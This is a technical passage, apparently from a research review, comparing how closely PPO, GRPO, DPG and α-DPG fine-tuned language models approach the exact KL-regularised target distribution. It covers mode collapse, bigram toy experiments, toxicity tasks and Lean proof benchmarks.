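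These results show that the bigram family contains policies much closer to the filtered model than the ones training found. But the best policies by forward KL pass only 43% of the time, so they would be of little use to a developer who wants correct answers. They also barely improve on the base model's forward KL. In the main run, the best bigram policy reduces it from $-\log 0.35=1.05$ nats to 1.02. The total variation result is stronger evidence against the training objective. In the main run, the trained policy ended up 0.67 from the filtered model, about as far as the untrained base model (0.65), even though the bigram family contains a policy at 0.37.

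### How much of the collapse comes from the model family?

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limited policy family combined with reverse KL, which favours validity over variety at small β. In the bigram policy, the last token depends only on the middle one, so a bigram policy that always passes can pair each middle token with only one first token. If it can produce 0-1-0, it can't produce 2-1-2. Such a policy can therefore produce at most three of the nine passing outputs. Since small β requires nearly full validity, even perfect optimisation would lose most of the variety.

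But perfect optimisation would not go from three outputs to one. *CoDMD (2026)*, a paper on video generation, gives a general formula that applies here. If a target is a mixture of components that share no outputs, and the policy covers only one of them, the reverse KL is the mismatch within that component minus the logarithm of the component's share of the target. If the policy reproduces its component exactly, the mismatch is zero, so the reverse KL is lowest when the policy covers the largest component.

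In the main run, 000 has about 33% of the filtered model's probability, and 000, 111 and 222 together have about 51%. At small β, a policy that always writes 000 is about $-\log 0.33=1.11$ nats from the target. A policy that writes all three in the right proportions is just as valid and is about $-\log 0.51=0.67$ nats away. A bigram can get arbitrarily close to this second policy by sampling the first token with suitable probabilities and then copying it. The limited family combined with reverse KL therefore explains at most 0.67 of the 1.11 nats. At least 0.44 nats arise because gradient ascent did not find the best policy in the family.

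At β = 0.01, those 0.44 nats change the objective by only 0.0044, so little pulls the policy back once it has settled on one output. The exact gradients also contribute, because the gradient for what follows a first token of 1 is proportional to the probability of starting with 1. Once the policy almost never starts with 1, it hardly learns what to write after it.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Dymetman also trained a policy that conditions on both previous tokens, as the base model does, so its policy family contains the exact target. This policy still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the path training took. He gives no figures for this experiment, but it shows that a policy can miss the target even when its family contains the target and the gradients are exact, with no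 sampling noise.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses small simulations to separate the effect of the distribution family from that of the optimiser. The simulations fit a target distribution with several peaks by minimising either forward or reverse KL. When the fitted distribution has to be a single bell curve, minimising reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across all of them. When each outcome can have its own probability, both directions recover the whole target. So reverse KL doesn't cause collapse on its own if the family can represent the target and the optimiser reaches it.

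We can't infer from these results how large the gap is in a large network. A transformer can attend to the first token, so it could easily pass Dymetman's check without losing any variety. Large networks may have similar trouble with harder checks, but the bigram results don't show which checks or how much variety would be lost. Unlike the model in this experiment, a large network also shares its parameters across many prompts and learns from samples.

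### Bad words in two-token completions

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2, a real language model, complete "This man is a", but they measured only one part of its output distribution exactly. They counted a completion as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words.

The word list makes the exact calculation possible. One pass through the model gives the probability that the first token is on the list. About 50,000 more passes, one for each first token not on the list, give the probability that the second token is on it. Computing the tilted distribution would be much harder, because the toxicity classifier that provides the reward would have to score every completion separately. The experiment therefore measures how often the policy produces a certain kind of bad output, not how far the policy is from the tilted distribution.

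Without a KL penalty, PPO and REINFORCE, the simpler policy-gradient method, soon made little further progress in reducing bad completions. Zhao and colleagues explain that both methods directly lower an output's probability only when they sample it. Each training step used 500 completions, so if one completion in 10,000 is bad, a bad one appears about once every 20 steps, and less often as the model improves.

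Progress would slow down even with exact gradients. Suppose a model has only two outputs, one good and one bad, each with its own adjustable score, and their rewards differ by $\Delta$. If the bad output has probability $p$, gradient ascent on the mean reward changes the difference between the scores at the rate $2p(1-p)\Delta$. Once $p$ is small, it shrinks roughly as $1/(2\Delta t)$, where $t$ is the training time, so each halving of $p$ takes twice as long as the one before. A real network may do better, because making one swear word less likely can make similar ones less likely too. The bigram policy has the same weakness, because an output that the policy rarely produces has a small gradient, whether training should remove that output or restore it.

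Zhao and colleagues' own method, RePULSe, got further by training a second model to find low-reward completions. This barely lowered mean reward, but none of the methods had much variety to preserve, because without a penalty the best policy is to always write the highest-scoring completion. Near the end of training, typical completions from the RePULSe policy were "member member" and "contributor contributor".

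With a KL penalty, the target distribution still gives bad completions some probability. If completions with swear words score 5 points lower than all others, the tilt multiplies their probability relative to other completions by $e^{-5/\beta}$. This factor is 0.61 at β = 10, 0.007 at β = 1 and about $2\times10^{-22}$ at β = 0.1. At β = 10, an optimally trained model would therefore still swear more than half as often as the base model. Any policy that swears less than the optimum has a lower penalised reward, because the optimum is unique.

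Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment with a penalty at β = 10, comparing RePULSe with versions of REINFORCE that give extra punishment to low-scoring outputs. At β = 0.1 and β = 1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty. At β = 10, RePULSe produced fewer bad completions at a similar penalised reward. Policies with the same penalised reward at the same β are equally far from the target in reverse KL, so in this experiment policies at similar distances from the target differed in how often they produced bad completions. The distances are only roughly equal because the penalised rewards come from 500 samples and three random seeds.

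A small distance from the target gives little reassurance about rare failures. At β = 0.1, the target almost never swears. If a policy still swore in one of every 10,000 completions, eliminating the swearing would raise its objective by only about 0.0004, far too little to notice in a training curve. Anyone concerned about such failures has to measure them separately.

### When the exact target is itself concentrated

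In the bigram experiment, the policy loses variety that the target has. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target can also have very little variety to begin with. They start from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the tilted distribution, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the target makes the better answer 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is about $10^{43}$. If the scores come from a reward model, a difference of 0.1 may be noise, but a perfectly trained policy would still give only one of the two answers.

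The simulations confirm that trained policies behave this way. When several actions had equal base probability but different rewards, a policy trained at small β chose only the highest-reward action. A policy trained at larger β spread its probability over more of the good actions, though still unevenly, and also gave more probability to poor ones.

Another simulation had two good regions. The one with reward 0.75 had a log-probability of about −4.05 under the base model, and the one with reward 1 had about −5.95. By the formula, they should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the more likely region under the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Under the target, the two regions' probabilities are within a factor of three of each other only for β between about 0.08 and 0.31. At β = 0.05, the region with the higher reward is 22 times as likely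 as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about $10^{10}$ times as likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models (2025)* proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every action that the base model can take. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents mode collapse or guarantees useful variety, because an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

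GX-Chen and colleagues say that with pass/fail rewards, the target is often concentrated on one kind of answer, while the target in Dymetman's experiment covers nine outputs. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a distribution diverse if all high-reward outputs have high probability. If the base model gives one correct solution 30% of the time and another 0.3% of the time, the target keeps that 100:1 ratio at every β, so it is not diverse by their definition. But the base model already had that ratio, so the tilt has not removed any variety among the correct solutions.

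Whether a loss of variety is evidence of a gap therefore depends on the reward. With graded rewards, a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time may have matched its target exactly. With pass/fail rewards, the target keeps the base model's proportions among passing outputs, so a policy that changes them has missed the target. In Dymetman's main run, 000 is less than twice as likely as 111 and 222 combined under the filtered model, but at least 249 times as likely under the policy trained at β = 0.01. The target can't explain this difference, and low entropy alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

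The conference version of the same work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse (2026)*, claims that the objective causes collapse whatever algorithm optimises it. This is true when the target is concentrated and the algorithm reaches it, but it doesn't fully explain the bigram results, which also depended on where training started.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by changing the reward. They choose a threshold for a good output and take as an anchor $z$ the good output that the base model produces most often. Every good output $y$ then receives the reward

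$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The extra reward for rare outputs exactly offsets their low base probability, so the new target gives all good outputs the same probability. This change reportedly improved both quality and diversity in language models and molecule-generating models. These results support the view that the usual target partly causes low diversity. But a policy trained this way is deliberately further from the base model conditioned on good outputs, so greater diversity does not mean it is closer to the original tilted distribution.

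The same caution applies to any comparison with a different known target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* divides each output's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which leads to a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Two outputs with rewards of 1 and 2 would then have probabilities in a ratio of 1:2. If the base model gives them equal probability, their ratio under the tilted distribution at β = 0.25 is about 1:55. A policy that matched the tilted distribution perfectly would therefore look badly collapsed when measured against the reward-proportional one.

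## How far from the exact distribution are language models trained with PPO?

In a 2024 paper on learned twists, Zhao and colleagues measured how far small language models trained with PPO were from the tilted distribution. On two tasks where exact sampling was practical, the distance was about one nat in both reverse and forward KL. On a harder task, it was 19 nats in reverse KL and 14 in forward KL. Zhao and colleagues also tested distributional policy gradient (DPG), which has the same target but minimises forward KL. Older experiments with DPG give some idea of how PPO does on targets further from the base model.

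### Three tasks with exact samples

In the first task, the 33-million-parameter story model TinyStories continues "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to the text being toxic, and β is 1. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then that probability, so a story given a 90% chance of being toxic gets nine times the weight of one given 10%. The target is therefore the base model conditioned on the classifier labeling the text toxic, which is the kind of distribution that the conditioning hypothesis is about.

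The second task works the same way. GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the factor is the probability that the text is a one-star review. Rejection sampling gives exact samples for both tasks.

In the third task, infilling, the TinyStories model must write 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token continuation. The reward is the base model's log-probability of the continuation given those 15 tokens. Bidirectional Monte Carlo provides exact samples without extra computation. One network handles every continuation by taking it as an extra input, and the results are averages over 2,000 continuations. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small version with two generated tokens and a one-token continuation.

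PPO and DPG trained networks of the same form, which started close to the base model's distribution. Each algorithm trained on about 205,000 sampled texts in the first two tasks and about 550,000 in the 15-token task. PPO took four gradient steps on each batch. Zhao and colleagues searched over learning rates for every method and repeated each run with five random seeds.

### How DPG differs from PPO

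DPG starts from the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)$, in which only the term $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log q]$ depends on the policy. Its gradient is an average over the target, but importance weights turn it into an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,\nabla\log q(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{q(y)}.$$

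Each DPG step samples outputs from the policy and raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its weight. If exact samples from the target are available, the weights are unnecessary, and DPG becomes ordinary supervised training on those samples.

PPO and DPG both use the penalised reward $s(y)=r(y)-\beta\log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$. Leaving aside clipping, PPO changes the log-probability of an output in proportion to $s(y)$ minus its average, while DPG weights the output by $w(y)=e^{s(y)/\beta}$. At the target, $s$ is the same for every output, so both algorithms stop there.

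The difference between DPG and a plain policy gradient on the penalised reward matters when the policy has almost dropped an output. In the poem example at β = 1, suppose the policy outputs "It is a masterpiece." 99.8% of the time and each of the other two answers 0.1% of the time. Under the target, "It needs work." has probability 27.9%. If each answer has its own adjustable score, DPG's expected push on the score of "It needs work." is the target probability minus the policy's, or 0.278. The plain policy gradient's expected push is 0.007, about 40 times smaller, because it shrinks with the answer's probability under the policy.

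DPG is noisy, however, because the policy gives that answer only once in a thousand draws, and the weight is then 600. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022), written partly to address this problem, subtracts a baseline from the weight to reduce the variance. The natural baseline is the average weight, which for DPG is $Z$ whatever the policy is. One can therefore estimate it from all the samples drawn so far, whereas the baseline in ordinary reinforcement learning changes with every update. Because no policy can raise this average, DPG is not maximising $w$ as a reward.

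### The measured distances

The table gives the results for PPO, DPG and the best proposal built from learned twists. Each produces a single text without reweighting. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over the five seeds.

| Task | Direction | PPO | DPG | Best twisted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | Reverse KL | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.11 ± 0.05 |
| | Forward KL | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
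| One-star reviews | Reverse KL | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| | Forward KL | 0.87 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.01 |
| Infilling, 15 tokens | Reverse KL | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 20.34 ± 0.36 |
| | Forward KL | 14.07 ± 0.50 | 4.90 ± 0.03 | 7.43 ± 0.04 |
| Infilling, 2 tokens | Reverse KL | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.42 ± 0.10 |
| | Forward KL | 1.09 ± 0.34 | 0.14 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.01 |

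PPO comes first only in reverse KL on the toxic stories. It is trained to minimise reverse KL, so a lead there is expected, as is a worse result in forward KL. On the reviews, PPO is behind even in reverse KL. The five runs also differed a lot. An interval of ±0.31 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 nats between seeds, so some runs probably ended well short of what PPO can reach. Given this spread, the gap between PPO and DPG in reverse KL is borderline, but the twisted proposal's lead is clear.

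The review experiment also sets a lower bound on how much of PPO's gap comes from optimisation. Twisted proposals and the policies that PPO trained have the same form: the base model's next-token probabilities multiplied by a learned factor. A twisted proposal came within 0.55 nats of the target, so PPO could have reached a policy that close, but it stopped at 1.04. At least 0.49 nats of the gap therefore come from the training run rather than from limits on what the network can represent. The gap also depends on network design. Zhao and colleagues got larger KL divergences when they trained only a new final layer on top of the base model than when they used bigger trainable parts. For the reviews, they trained a three-layer network on top of a frozen GPT-2 Medium, so fine-tuning the whole model might give a different result.

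### What a gap of one nat looks like

A reverse KL of 0.98 nats over a whole story means that the policy's outputs are, by geometric mean, 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the target. Spread over the story's 20 tokens, this is about 0.05 nats per token, equivalent to turning a 50/50 choice into about 66/34 at every token. The reviews have a similar total KL over half as many tokens, so their KL per token is about twice as large.

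The same total could instead come from one large error. Suppose the target puts 26% of its probability on one kind of story, but the policy writes that kind 92% of the time. If the policy is otherwise right, its reverse KL is 0.98 and its forward KL is 1.32, the same as PPO's on the toxic stories. The KL values alone therefore cannot distinguish a policy that is slightly off everywhere from one that writes mostly about a single theme. The second case would be much worse for a safety argument that relies on how often a model shows a particular behaviour.

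A gap of this size is easy to correct by reweighting the PPO policy's samples to match the exact target. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, this takes about $e^{1.32}$, or four, stories per estimate. On the 15-token infilling task, it takes about $e^{14.07}$, or 1.3 million, samples from the PPO policy for a typical continuation, compared with about 130 from the DPG policy.

Whether one nat is a good result also depends on how far the base model was from the target before training, and the published tables leave it out. There is a simple bound on it, however. In the first two tasks, $Z$ is the average classifier score of the base model's texts, and since no score exceeds 1,

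$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\log Z\le-\log Z.$$

If the average toxicity score were 1%, the base model's forward KL from the target would be at most 4.6 nats, and PPO would have reduced it by at most 3.3 nats. If the average were 20%, the base model's forward KL would be at most 1.6 nats, and PPO would have barely reduced it. Anyone repeating the experiment could settle which case applies by reporting the rejection sampler's acceptance rate, which equals $Z$.

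### Why infilling is so much harder

An opening that must lead into "others and make them feel safe" has fewer possible forms than a toxic story. One of the DPG model's openings fits because it ends with "Mia loved to help", but a twisted proposal with a larger KL produced "She always helped her", which doesn't lead into the required ending. The target gives openings that don't fit very little probability, so a single one can add tens of nats to the reverse KL. On average, PPO's outputs are about 260 million times as likely under the policy as under the target.

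DPG had a large advantage in this task because it trained on exact samples. The base model wrote 25 tokens, and DPG learned to predict the first 15 from the last ten, as in supervised learning. PPO had to generate its own openings and learn from how well the continuation followed. This makes the comparison of training objectives unfair to PPO, but PPO's inability to use exact samples when they exist is a real limitation.

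Exact samples helped DPG in an extra experiment on the toxic stories, which used fewer training texts than the main runs. DPG reached a reverse KL of 1.51 nats and a forward KL of 1.50 nats when it trained on exact samples, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 with the same number of approximate ones. But exact samples probably don't explain all of the results, because the four methods for learning twists also used them for infilling, and all four ended up with a higher reverse KL than PPO. In forward KL, two of the four were clearly better than PPO, one was slightly worse and one was much worse.

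PPO may even have moved the model further from the infilling target in forward KL. Averaged over continuations, the base model's forward KL to the target is the mutual information between the first 15 tokens and the next ten, which measures how much easier the continuation is to predict when the opening is known. PPO's forward KL is 14.07 nats, so it improved on the base model only if knowing the opening makes each of the ten tokens more than 1.4 nats easier to predict on average. Even if PPO increased the forward KL, it could still have improved its own objective by producing fewer openings that don't fit the continuation, while also losing some that do.

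The two-token version is a useful check because task difficulty explains less of PPO's distance from the target there. DPG's KL divergence from the target was at most 0.16 nats in both directions. PPO's reverse KL was 0.52 nats, and its forward KL was 1.09 nats, more than seven times DPG's. Exact samples also helped DPG in this version, but its result still shows that the network could represent a much better policy than the one PPO found.

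### How far the results carry over

The models are small and the texts are very short. If the gap per token on the toxic stories stayed the same, a 1,000-token answer would be 49 nats from its target. That extrapolation is a guess. The gap would grow more slowly if most tokens in a long answer had little effect on the reward, because a good policy would leave those tokens nearly unchanged.

The tilts in the first two tasks are also mild. At β = 0.1, a story rated 90% toxic would get about 3.5 billion ($9^{10}$) times the weight of one rated 10%. Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples at this β, so the gap there is unknown.

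Finally, the distances depend on when training stops. On the toxic stories, both KL divergences for DPG with approximate samples were less than half as large after the full runs as after the shorter ones. Longer PPO runs might also have come closer to the exact distribution, so the table gives the distance after a fixed amount of sampling, not the smallest distance each algorithm can reach.

### Earlier experiments with the filtered model

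In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman trained GPT-2 on 17 pass/fail tasks that the base model rarely passes. Nine required a particular word, four required any word from a list, and four required a classifier to assign the text to a class such as "very positive". The target was the base model filtered to keep only passing texts, so the base model's forward KL to it is $-\log A$, where $A$ is the pass rate. For the required words, this ranges from 5.0 nats for "US", which appears in seven texts per thousand, to 9.7 for "amusing", which appears in six per 100,000.

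Khalifa and colleagues compared DPG with PPO trained on a reward with a KL penalty, following a 2019 recipe by Ziegler and colleagues. Their adaptive version of DPG samples from a frozen copy of the policy and replaces the copy whenever it estimates that the current policy is closer to the target. Averaged over the 17 tasks, DPG's forward KL fell steadily and ended below PPO's, and PPO's training was much less stable.

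This comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage, because the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is a tilted distribution, not the filtered model. By the formula for forward KL to the filtered model, even a perfect solution that passes with probability $v$ would be $-\log v$ nats away. But the difference in targets probably doesn't explain the result, because PPO's average pass rate was slightly higher than DPG's, which should have made its $-\log v$ smaller. PPO's extra distance must come mostly from having the wrong proportions among the passing texts.

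These proportions were very wrong in one task, where Khalifa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from the PPO policy trained for "very positive" text. The same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, made up 4,418 of them, and another sentence made up 3,560. Each sample they print from the DPG policy occurred only once.

These counts allow a rough estimate of the gap. Two sentences take up 80% of the PPO policy's probability. If the target gives those two almost no probability, its forward KL to the policy is at least about $-\log 0.20$, or 1.6 nats. If the filtered model produces each sentence once in 10,000 texts, the reverse KL is at least 6.3 nats. This second bound holds for the tilted distribution at every β, because no β gives a passing text more probability than the filtered model does. The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a policy like this one is very unlikely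 to be a reweighted version of GPT-2 at any strength. It is also only one example from a training method that the experimenters found unstable, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

After 30,000 steps, DPG's average pass rate was still below 100%, though rising. In related experiments on biographies, every text had to be about a given profession, and half were supposed to be about women. Between 75% and 93% of DPG's texts were about the required profession. A 75% pass rate adds only 0.29 nats to the forward KL, so the objective does little to correct the shortfall.

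In 2022, Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on six pass/fail tasks with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They found that the KL penalty limited PPO's drift from the base model, but the policy's outputs still became less varied. They again describe PPO's training as very unstable. DPG, with or without the baseline, kept more variety and drifted less than PPO.

The baseline greatly reduced the number of samples DPG needed. With the baseline and batches of 256, half of DPG's texts included the required word, "amazing", after a million samples. Without the baseline, at the same batch size, it never reached half. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, it needed four million samples. Even a million samples is a lot of computation for one word in short texts from a small model, which suggests why forward KL is not an easy replacement for PPO when good outputs are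 rare.

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues used work on DPG to argue that KL-penalised training works because it minimises a KL divergence, not because it maximises reward. They say that maximising reward without the divergence makes the model degenerate, while DPG works well by minimising a divergence, though it isn't reinforcement learning. The experiments support the first half of this argument, since plain reward maximisation drifted furthest and lost a great deal of variety. But KL-penalised PPO also minimises a divergence to a well-behaved target, and it still failed to reach that target on the "very positive" task, where it produced one of two sentences 80% of the time.

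Zhao and colleagues report that Go and colleagues (2023) later responded to the loss of diversity under reverse KL by deriving policy gradients for any f-divergence, a family of distances that includes forward and reverse KL. The method is meant to let developers choose how heavily training penalises a model for dropping outputs compared with producing outputs that are unlikely under the target.

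## What does GRPO converge to when answers are marked right or wrong?

The tilted distribution is the optimum of PPO's KL-penalised objective, so any distance left after training means the model didn't reach that optimum. GRPO may have a different optimum, because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation and puts the KL penalty in the loss. With pass/fail rewards, these changes affect only the strength of the tilt. But many GRPO runs drop the penalty, and the objective then no longer has a unique optimum.

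### The policy at which GRPO stops changing

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for stationary policies, which maximise GRPO's objective when the sampled groups come from the policy itself. They leave out clipping, which doesn't matter when updates are small.

GRPO's penalty is the K3 estimator, averaged over samples from the old policy. When the old and new policies are the same, this average equals the drift, but its gradient is different because GRPO holds the samples fixed while it differentiates. The derivative with respect to the probability of an output $y$ is $1-\pi_0(y)/q(y)$, whereas the derivative of the drift is $1-\log(\pi_0(y)/q(y))$. Up to a constant, GRPO therefore follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$, with the arguments swapped. Balancing this penalty against the expected advantage $a(y)$, which averages to zero under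 the policy, gives

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{1-a(y)/\beta}.$$

A tilted distribution would have a multiplier proportional to $e^{a(y)/\beta}$ instead. The two multipliers are similar when advantages are small compared with β, but GRPO's grows without limit as an advantage approaches β.

With pass/fail rewards, every correct output has the same advantage, and so does every wrong one. GRPO's stationary policy therefore multiplies all correct outputs by one factor and all wrong outputs by a smaller one, which is exactly what tilting does. On each prompt it is a tilted distribution, though not at the nominal β. If the base model passes with probability $A$ and groups are large, the stationary validity $v$ satisfies $v-A=\sqrt{v(1-v)}/\beta$, and the solution is

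$$v=\frac{1+2\beta^2A+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2A(1-A)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty instead of K3. He assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum before the policy draws new samples. Each round then produces a tilted distribution with an effective β of $\beta\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, where $v$ is the validity after the previous round. The square root is never above 0.5, so the tilt is always at least twice as strong as the nominal β implies. The next validity is

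$$v_{\text{new}}=\frac{A}{A+(1-A)\,e^{-1/(\beta\sqrt{v(1-v)})}}.$$

(Mroueh adds a small constant inside the square root to keep the root above zero.) The table gives the resulting validity for a prompt that the base model answers correctly 20% of the time.

| β | Tilted distribution | GRPO with K3 penalty | GRPO with ordinary KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 68% |
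| 0.5 | 65% | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

With ordinary KL, dividing by the standard deviation can cause a runaway effect. At β = 0.5, the first round raises validity to 97%. The standard deviation is then small, which strengthens the tilt and raises validity to 99.998% in the next round. At β = 1, the rounds settle at 68%, but a policy that started above about 94% would rise to nearly 100%. The same prompt and β can therefore lead to two end points. With the K3 penalty, GRPO tilts more than the nominal β implies when β is large and less when β is small, because its failure rate shrinks only in proportion to $\beta^2$, while that of the tilted distribution shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$.

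The strength also depends on the prompt. Under the K3 formula at β = 1, GRPO's stationary policy matches a tilted distribution with β = 0.57 if the base model passes half the time, but β = 0.22 if it passes 1% of the time. So, like best-of-n, GRPO can be on the reward–KL frontier for each prompt but not when averaged over prompts. With groups of two instead of large groups, the 67% in the table falls to 45%.

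With graded rewards, GRPO's stationary policy is no longer on the frontier. In the poem example at β = 1, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the stationary policy for large groups gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.23, 0.22 and 0.55. The tilted distribution with the same mean reward gives them 0.16, 0.35 and 0.49, and the reverse KL between the two distributions is 0.045 nats.

Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO converges to the ordinary target if the KL term is corrected to have the same gradient as the drift and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. With groups of size $G$, the tilt then has $1-1/G$ times its nominal strength, or three quarters for groups of four.

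These formulas describe where idealised training ends, but a real run can stop far short. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, although the formula predicts nearly 100% for every question the base model sometimes gets right. The gap between actual and predicted success shrank during training and then levelled off. Some shortfall is expected because the run did not train on the test questions and the base model may be unable to solve some of them.

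### What remains without the KL penalty

Without a penalty, which always-passing policy training reaches depends on the path it takes. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 15% of the time, another correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer 80% of the time. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the exact gradient of the mean reward raises each correct answer's score at a rate proportional to its probability, so the more common one gains faster. The ratio between the correct answers starts at 3:1 and grows to about 12:1 when 90% of answers are correct and about 38:1 when 99% are. The filtered model would keep it at 3:1. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not the path.

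*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified model of reasoning, in which a solution is a path through a graph. Some correct paths include a step that the base model rarely takes. With exact expected gradients and no KL penalty, PPO, GRPO and two simpler methods eventually push the probability of every such path below any chosen level. The trained model then fails on questions that only those paths can solve. Adding a KL penalty or leaving out easy questions helps preserve the rare paths.

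This theorem overstates the problem for a model that can distinguish between individual questions. In the theorem's simplified setting, the policy is given only the type of question, so it must use the same path probabilities for easy and hard cases of that type. Dropping rare paths can then raise the average reward. A language model is given the whole question, so it could in principle keep a rare method for the cases that need it. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

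### Why compare with the filtered model?

The tilted distribution and both versions of GRPO with a penalty assign different total probabilities to correct outputs, but all three keep the base model's proportions among those outputs. Each one, conditioned on correctness, is therefore the filtered model. This lets an experimenter test a GRPO policy by comparing its correct outputs with the filtered model, without knowing the effective β. All three targets also approach the filtered model as the penalty shrinks to zero.

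This distribution is also easy to sample exactly with rejection sampling, even for long proofs and chains of reasoning, as long as the base model sometimes succeeds. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, collecting 100 exact samples takes about 25,600 attempts.

### Training towards the filtered model on Lean proofs

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* trains directly towards the filtered model, using the policy gradients for f-divergences that Go and colleagues introduced. It chooses the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. For a policy $q$ and the filtered model $p$, and α strictly between 0 and 1,

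$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{1-\sum_y q(y)^{\alpha}\,p(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Unlike reverse KL, this divergence is finite even if the policy sometimes fails. The parameter α sets how heavily it penalizes failures relative to missing correct outputs. Suppose one policy has the right proportions among correct outputs but fails 1% of the time, while another always passes but never produces some correct outputs that make up half of the filtered model's probability. At α = 0.25, the first policy's divergence is 0.013 and the second's is 2.16. At α = 0.999, the values are about 10 and 0.69, so the first policy now has the larger divergence.

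The training method, α-DPG, samples from the policy and gives each output the score

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;10\right\},$$

then subtracts the average score of the other samples for the same prompt. A wrong answer always scores −1. At α = 0, a correct answer that the policy produces ten times too rarely scores 9, while one it produces ten times too often scores −0.9. At α = 0.999, both scores are within 0.003 of zero, so the method only distinguishes right from wrong and behaves like an ordinary policy gradient. The cap of 10 keeps training stable when α is small, but it also limits how strongly the method can restore a very rare solution.

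Computing $p(y)$ requires the base model's pass rate on each problem, which the method estimates from the same four samples it trains on. Estimating it from 128 base-model samples instead gave no clear advantage.

The experiment used Lean, a proof assistant that automatically checks formal mathematical proofs. The base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, has seven billion parameters. The study trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on another 200. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step. The study measured precision as pass@1 and coverage as pass@256, drawing 256 proofs per test problem. For GRPO, it used the Dr. GRPO variant, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

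| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
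| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

ReMax, RLOO and GPG, like GRPO, are policy-gradient methods without a critic. GRPO without a penalty gained almost 15 points of precision and lost 5.5 points of coverage. Low values of α gave the best coverage with a moderate gain in precision, and values near 1 matched or slightly beat GRPO on both. Each test problem is worth half a point of coverage, so α = 0.25 beat the base model by only four problems, which could be chance.

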